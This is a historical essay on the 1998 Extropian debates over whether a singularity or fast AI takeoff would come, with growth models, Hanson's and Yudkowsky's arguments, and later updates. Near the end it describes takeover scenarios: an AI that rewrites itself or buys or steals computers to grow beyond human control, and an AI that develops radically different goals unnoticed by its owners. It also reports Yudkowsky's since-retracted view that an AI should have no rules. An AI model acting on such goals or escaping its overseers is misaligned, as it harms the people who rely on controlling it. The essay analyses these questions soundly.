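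Sandberg thought people used the word "singularity" for three different things. One was a Transcension, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Another was an inflexion point, where progress stops accelerating and begins to slow. The third was a prediction horizon, a date beyond which we can't foresee or understand much. He considered the first the most dangerous, because believers tend to stop asking questions, much as religious people may do when they appeal to the will of God. Hanson quoted this remark in his comment.

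Sandberg's comment was mainly about inequality. If each invention helps its owners make the next one, a small lead might grow until one group dominates everyone else. But inventions also spread, because companies sell them, scientists publish them, and a group that teaches its neighbours gains better trading partners. Sandberg's example was the mobile phone. Swedes had nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, and a large share of them owned one by 1998.

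He also argued that advanced projects need specialists from many fields, so a small group can't get far ahead in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely would be between a small nation and the whole world economy in size. To dominate, a group would have to be far ahead, detect and block every rival, and be willing to risk desperate counterattacks. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Sandberg also expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to emerge among competing groups, after many prototypes.

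Hanson admitted that he had assumed little about technology that amplifies intelligence, which might speed up both invention and its spread. His argument is weakest there, because an advantage that normally lasts a few years could be decisive if one group makes decades of progress in that time. In his reply, Vinge imagined such a case, with two states racing to build military superintelligence. Each was convinced that the first to succeed would win for good, and each took bigger risks as the race shortened to hours. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction.

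### A model of explosive growth

Sandberg had sketched his problem on the list in February 1998, with equations in which each group's technology grew exponentially and also leaked to the others. At that point he doubted that the leaks would keep the gaps between groups finite. Hanson urged him to start from economists' existing growth models instead of making up equations. Hanson meant to learn the field himself but wished some Extropian would do it first. Sandberg joked that Hanson was the economist and should develop the "Universal Theory of Singularities".

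A month later, Hanson finished *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), in which he asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. He treated machines, skills and knowledge as capital, meaning anything that helps make what people want. Technology determines how many profitable projects there are, and so how much capital people can usefully invest, while human nature determines how much they are willing to save.

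In the model, savers want a 3% return for waiting. They also want an extra percentage point for each point of growth in consumption per person, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now. If consumption per person grows at 2%, the return must be 5%. Total growth, including population growth, equals this return multiplied by an adjusted savings rate, which is the share of capital devoted to making more capital divided by the share of the benefits that investors keep. With population growing at 1.4% a year, Hanson's equations give these results:

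| Adjusted savings rate | Return on investment | Yearly growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 68% (estimate for 1995) | 5% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% |
| 99% | 160% | 157% |

In Hanson's slow mode, at the top of the table, better technology mainly makes people save more and barely changes returns. In the fast mode, near the bottom, people already save nearly all they can, so better technology can raise returns and growth enormously. Hanson estimated that the adjusted savings rate had risen from 34% in 1825, for which he had data from only seven countries, to 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. If the trend continued, the rate would not approach 100% until around 2150.

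A single technology would bring the fast mode sooner only if it greatly raised the return on the worst project still worth funding. Improving the best projects would do little, because investors race to be first and start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, losing most of the extra profit in the race.

The technology would also have to improve almost every kind of capital, or whatever it left out would become a bottleneck. For example, Hanson argued that if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would still pay for delivery, which he said made up most of the price. Besides making goods cheaply, nanotechnology would have to speed up training, distribution, legal decisions and the approval of new products. Finally, investment would have to benefit people other than the investors, because otherwise the adjusted savings rate could never reach 100%.

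The model assumes that future investors will be about as patient and cautious as people are now. Uploads might not be, since Hanson expected selection to change their values. The model also treats labour as a kind of capital, but doesn't cover the case where factories could make workers.

### From one growth mode to the next

By the time the paper appeared, Hanson had a more dramatic forecast. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), posted to the list on 5 June 1998, he wrote that economic history looked like a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. If the pattern held, a faster mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. He dated the first version of the full paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), to 11 September, in the middle of the Vinge debate.

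A week after the debate ended, Finney brought up this work as evidence for a singularity. In *Singularity*, a post of 27 September, Hanson (1998) replied that he had never said the singularity wouldn't happen, only that its supporters hadn't explained it clearly or argued for it coherently. He called the trend in growth rates the strongest case he had heard. He suggested uploads or AIs as a cause, because they would let the labour force grow faster than the human population.

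Hanson had already made an exception for uploads and AIs in 1996, when Finney asked whether the economy might come to grow as fast as computers improved. Hanson answered that whichever cost falls most slowly tends to set the pace of growth. He thought computers were unlikely to set it "before uploads or AIs".

Hanson announced a formal model on 30 September 1998. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, he found that machines able to replace workers could easily raise growth rates tenfold or more (Hanson, 1998). In a later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers start with the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. At first they make the remaining human work more valuable and wages rise, but once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he was predicting an economy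 that would double in weeks (Hanson, 2000).

Hanson set out the numbers in a 2004 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. The human population doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. The industrial economy was doubling every 15 years, and he estimated that this would fall to every six. Each new mode therefore grew roughly 150 to 300 times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to one or two weeks, and he expected it within about 70 years. In his illustration, growth rises from an ordinary 6% in 2040 to 14% in 2043 and 500% in 2046.

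In *Robin Hanson*, Finney (2004) sent the essay to the list's successor and asked how it fitted with the June 1998 paper, in which Hanson had thought it unlikely that one technology could quickly bring fast growth. The essay contains most of the answer. Labour receives about 70% of the world's income, and almost every project needs it. A machine that does nearly everything people do would therefore improve even the worst investments, which the 1998 paper required for fast growth, while cheap electricity or manufacturing would not.

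Hanson's date for a new growth mode is much less secure than the mechanism, because he extrapolated it from the beginnings of farming and industry, plus an earlier comparison with the growth of animal brains. In a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Econlib (2008), he described two opposing forces in every era. Innovators run out of easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. He had stressed the first force in the Vinge debate, but his forecast of a new mode requires the second to be stronger.

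### Economists on AI and growth now

Some people in Silicon Valley now expect something similar, though slower. They predict that AI able to outperform most people at desk jobs will soon raise economic growth to 20 or 30% a year, according to an article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish*. The economy would then double about every three or four years, near the slow end of Hanson's June 1998 range.

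Many economists expect much less for now, for reasons close to Hanson's bottlenecks, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls weak links. If AI did half the work behind a product instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, output could only double. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these links. In August, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) pointed out that Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly, so rapid progress in AI is not evidence against his forecast, though a broad rise in economic growth in the next few years would be.

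Economists and AI optimists disagree widely about how much AI will speed up growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might become detectable after 2100. Coey attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

Jones does not rule out explosive growth. In slides from February 2026, he also considers machines that do every human task more cheaply, and one of his two scenarios is a dramatic acceleration. Such machines were Hanson's condition for explosive growth in 1998, so the two differ mostly over when the machines will arrive and how fast the economy would then grow. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing its dangers sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one. His example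 is someone who uses a superhuman programming system to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

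## What did Hanson and Yudkowsky dispute in 1998?

Hanson's growth models allowed for an economy that doubles in weeks. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change, in which a single AI redesigns itself and surpasses human abilities within a year, or even an hour. On 17 September 1998, near the end of the Vinge debate, Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend "explosive growth", and asked for his best argument.

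### Recursive Moore's law

Hanson first examined an argument that Yudkowsky had posted to the list in November 1996. Yudkowsky wrote that computer power doubles every two years, and that once computers do the research it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four years. After ten doublings computers would be 1,024 times faster, with about a day and a half of the four years left for all the remaining doublings. Hanson replied at the time that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a reason to expect a doubling every two subjective years.

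On 18 September 1998 Hanson quoted a longer version of the argument from Yudkowsky's website. He called it the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, then compared it with history. If the pace of hardware progress depends on the thinking of all humanity, it should have risen with the population. But for a long time humanity grew while computers did not improve at all, and the tripling of the population since 1930 had not shortened doubling times to match. If the pace depends only on the people who design hardware, doubling their number next year should double the pace, which Hanson did not expect. He also believed that the past fifty years of chip design were evidence against it, though he had no figures and asked whether anyone else did.

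Damien Sullivan, another list member, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the two-year doubling already included some of the feedback. He thought computers would take over more of the work, but he didn't see why the result would be explosive rather than merely exponential.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that it was not a plausible forecast. He still considered it a "least-case argument", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson objected that a least case also needs defending, since its assumptions might be too generous in other ways. When Hanson pressed for a technical analysis of timing, Yudkowsky refused to produce growth equations. He said he could fake a graph from past trends, but it would be a "statistical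 lie".

Yudkowsky was less cautious about dates. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project-scale effort, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity between one hour and one year later. With much less computing power, he thought he would need ten years, and he believed a substantial fraction of the existing Internet would be enough. The forecast was never tested because he never received Manhattan Project-scale support.

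### A few big wins or many small ones?

The dispute had begun eleven days earlier with a remark by Max More. More was sure that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman minds. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Human AI to superhuman* by describing a seed AI, his term for an AI built to redesign and improve itself. He expected it to stall at first because it would not understand its own architecture. Once it understood this, it would reach a "Transcend Point", where each gain in intelligence makes the program more efficient and the greater efficiency allows a further gain at least as large. The AI would then rapidly surpass human level.

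Yudkowsky explained why he expected a jump with an example in which the first seed AI needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. If it learns to run as efficiently as a brain, its old abilities take up only 1% of its hardware, and it can use the other 99% to become smarter. He granted that an AI with less power to spare might get stuck at human level, but thought this would last ten years at most.

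Hanson replied on 8 September with three lessons from the history of human progress. The first, which he had also told Vinge, was that people make the easy improvements first. The second was that the whole world economy improves together, instead of one creature improving itself. The third was that most growth comes from many small improvements, because easy big ones are rare. He said that people had learned similar lessons from writing AI programs, and asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of big improvements.

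Yudkowsky saw the history of AI differently, as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". He listed the speech-recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and EURISKO. EURISKO was the closest of these to a seed AI, because Douglas Lenat had written it to discover useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules.

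Hanson answered that if a handful of insights accounted for most progress, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as an expert. He added that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own conclusion from EURISKO, which was that researchers had already found most of the big wins. Lenat had gone on to Cyc, a project to collect an enormous number of small pieces of knowledge.

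Yudkowsky wrote the page the same day, with one sentence for each win. His sentence for neural networks described capturing a pattern in many small, trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly. He said that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand, because it is one large and complicated insight. On Cyc, he said "Lenat's wrong" and that the project had missed its major goals.

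This met only half of Hanson's test. Yudkowsky had shown that the insights were short, but a reader of his five sentences could not have built any of the five programs. He and Hanson disagreed about whether the years of training that reader lacked go into one big idea or thousands of small ones. Cyc's trouble did not settle the question, since a project can collect the wrong small pieces.

Two weeks later, the two returned to the subject through a discussion of biology. Yudkowsky had cited a model by the biologist Allen Orr in which adaptation comes from a few large mutations and many small ones. In a thread that began with *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (Hanson 1998), Hanson pointed out that the model assumes a sudden change in what the environment rewards. He argued that AI researchers had found the big ideas early and that the rate of discovery had fallen since. Some ideas had to wait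 for faster computers and kept turning up steadily, he said, but none was large enough to make AI programs ten times more productive on average. He also told Yudkowsky that young people entering AI were stereotypically sure their own untested designs would change everything.

Yudkowsky admitted this, but hoped that his "Personal Improbability Field" was large enough to break the rule. He said that newcomers usually had a single great idea, whereas he had toolboxes full of them. In *AI big wins*, Hanson (1998) replied that plenty of cocky youngsters had full toolboxes, and compared them to gunslingers who expect to survive the winter because they carry more than one gun.

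### Analogy or design?

Neither could persuade the other because they disagreed about what counted as evidence. Nobody had ever observed an AI that substantially redesigned itself, so Hanson looked at other processes in which abilities grow. On 17 September he listed ten, including the evolution of the biosphere, scientific progress, the growth of cities and the experience of particular learning programs, and asked Yudkowsky which were relevant.

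Yudkowsky saw no need to reason from analogies because he already had a design, which he had described in a long web page called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. His main reason was that the feedback was different, since evolution improves human brains, while a seed AI improves itself. Hanson replied that cultures also change themselves, because adults can choose what to teach the young. Yudkowsky did not think this was the same loop, because smarter brains had produced more culture and more people but had not produced still smarter brains.

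That is a real difference, and Hanson's list contains no case with the full loop. But Yudkowsky's design could support his forecast only as far as there was evidence that it worked, and he had not built it. He said the valid reasons for his forecast were accessible only to people with the technical knowledge. Hanson, a former AI researcher, had read the whole page and said he could find no argument in it about speed.

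They also talked past each other about what a takeoff would look like. Yudkowsky compared it to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson said such breakthroughs had raised growth rates rather than levels, and that the number of Cro-Magnons did not multiply by a hundred in a few years. He thought history supported a forecast of faster growth, but not of "AI gods in a few weeks". To make the forecast testable, he proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn. Yudkowsky said he neither knew nor cared about economic growth, and was predicting a machine with a billion times a human's raw power.

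### Must the curve be flat or sharp?

On 24 September Hanson translated Yudkowsky's description into equations. Let P be power (the speed of the hardware), O optimization (how efficiently the code uses it) and I intelligence (what the AI can do with it). P', O' and I' are the rates at which these grow. An AI that spends all its time on one of them achieves

- P' = A(P, O, I) if it works on power,
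- O' = B(P, O, I) if it works on optimization,
- I' = C(P, O, I) if it works on intelligence.

An AI that divides its time into fractions a, b and c gets P' = aA, O' = bB and I' = cC. The dispute was entirely about the functions A, B and C, which describe how much a given mind can achieve by working on itself.

Yudkowsky replied, "Exactly." He simplified by holding power constant, because he doubted that an early AI could design better chips. He then followed intelligence in steps. At each step, the AI makes the gain that C allows at its current level of intelligence, and that gain raises the level for the next step. He claimed that for any reasonable function the result is "either flat or sharp", meaning that the gains either peter out or sustain each other.

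Hanson disagreed. If C is concave, so that each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate of progress than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, growth is faster than exponential but "may still be very slow for a long time". He asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic.

A simple family of curves shows that Hanson was right about the mathematics. Let I' = kI^a, with intelligence starting at 1. Here k sets the overall speed, and a sets how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. With k at 0.01 per year, intelligence develops as follows:

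| a | Formula | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1 + kt/2)² | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | e^(kt) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − kt) | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The first curve is polynomial and the second exponential, and neither is flat or sharp. The third becomes infinite at time 1/k, which is 100 years, but it is hard to tell from the others for the first half-century, so an observer in year 50 could easily mistake it for ordinary progress.

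Yudkowsky's second argument does not depend on the shape of the curve. Computers work at very different speeds from brains, so he thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if an AI improved at just the pace that people would call steady. The argument has some merit, because the equation does not fix the timescale. With a = 1, intelligence doubles every 69 years if k is 0.01 per year, but every 69 hours if k is 0.01 per hour. But as long as people supply the chips, the experiments and much of the programming, their speed partly determines k. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he added that human programmers might be unable to work on changes that happened on other timescales.

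Yudkowsky had also offered an equation for technology in general, t' = e^t, which reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson answered that, with different constants, substantial growth could still take centuries. Within a day, Yudkowsky agreed that the equation was as worthless as the argument from Moore's law. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky kept offering arguments and then giving them up. Hanson wrote that many systems have feedback without exploding, and that he was still waiting for a reason to think AI was one of the rare systems that explode.

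### The best ideas first

On 25 September Hanson applied his argument about easy improvements to a seed AI. He imagined an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself, each of which would either fail or make it 10% better. As the AI improved, it could evaluate and carry out any given idea faster. But it would sensibly have started with the ideas that looked easiest and most promising, so later it would have to go through more failures to find each success, and each success would take more work. Hanson asked why the AI's abilities should grow faster than the problems got harder.

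Yudkowsky replied, "Now _that's_ the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" He accepted that progress slows in this way for a mind at a fixed level of intelligence, but his argument was about what happens as intelligence rises from one level to the next. He imagined a world in which all physicists had exactly the same ability. They would get nowhere on gravity until they all became Newtons, then make a burst of discoveries and stall until they all became Einsteins. He argued that human science advances steadily because it mixes many levels of talent, while an AI is more like a single person. He compared an AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung. If the climber can't reach the next rung fairly soon, more time at the same height will hardly help.

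Hanson said the same problem arises at the level of architectures, because programmers also try their best ideas for those first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the levels an AI reaches by improving itself. He said each jump in intelligence lets the AI write a new list, and that if it can't write one, it has stalled.

This was his best reply, because it identifies something a fixed list leaves out. But the new list also has easy and hard items, and the AI has already used up whatever it could see from the level below. In the equation above, a is greater than 1 only if new ideas arrive quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty. Hanson observed on 28 September that scientists and economies also keep adding to their lists and changing their rankings, and that this had rarely led to faster-than-exponential growth. He wrote that there was always a "potential" for it, and asked whether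 anyone had arguments that this case would be different. By then the exchange was hard for others to follow, because Yudkowsky had accidentally sent several replies to Hanson alone. He reposted two of them on 1 October.

### What they did not dispute

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about speed and hardly at all about danger. Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come, and in a 1996 announcement of his website he gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as getting there as fast as possible. He also opposed giving an AI goals. When another member suggested that an AI should follow its own rational self-interest, Yudkowsky replied on 14 September 1998 that there should be "no basic rules at all", not even to serve humans or the truth. He called any goal the AI could not have reached by pure logic a "coercion" and said it would drive the AI insane. He listed the destruction of humanity by a superintelligence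 among the events his theory could not rule out, but he did not base any plan of action on that possibility.

He later reversed his position. In the 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that the goal system he designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". It would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. He had come to see intelligence as a process that steers the future towards some outcome, and realised that the outcome could be anything. Speed mattered much more to him when he argued with Hanson again, because a fast takeoff would leave no time to correct a machine with the wrong goals.

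### The argument after 1998

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the debate on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, repeating much of what they had said before. Yudkowsky praised EURISKO and said Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc, and Hanson defended Cyc. Yudkowsky again argued that a self-improving AI would fizzle or explode, since only a very particular rate of diminishing returns would produce steady growth. He accused Hanson of relying on surface analogies. Hanson answered in the post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that he was applying general concepts that economists had already tested on many cases.

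In 2008 Hanson concentrated on whether growth would be local. His main argument was that economies improve together, which he had mentioned in passing in 1998. He opened with "UberTool", an imaginary company whose tools improve one another so quickly that it expects to take over most of the world economy, and asked what evidence would convince an investor. He expected AI projects to copy, buy and share each other's advances, so that no single project could outgrow everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a project with the right architecture would gain little from its rivals' work and could pass them all in days or weeks.

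Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, came closer to what Hanson had asked for fifteen years before. He defined the central question as the return on "cognitive reinvestment": how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by spending its present ability on better hardware or better algorithms. He borrowed a number, k, from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in a pile of uranium. (It is not the k in the table above.) Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. He then described three cases:

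- With k below 1, each gain costs exponentially more effort, and self-improvement fizzles.
- With k slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- With k well above 1 and quick reinvestment, one AI rewrites its software or buys or steals more computers, and grows beyond human control.

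The middle case is the steady progress that Yudkowsky had called unrealistic in 1998. He still thought the third case more likely. His new evidence was that human brains had improved substantially during evolution without needing exponentially more time for each step. He also asked both sides to write down their growth curves, so that historical data could prove some of them wrong. In 1998 he had dismissed such exercises as a way of making guesses look rigorous.

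Hanson has remained sceptical of a sudden local takeoff. In *AI Risk, Again*, a March 2023 blog post, he wrote that it would require several unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a way to improve itself that was far better than anyone else's, and the method would have to keep working over an enormous range. The AI would also have to become an agent with radically different goals without its owners noticing anything wrong.
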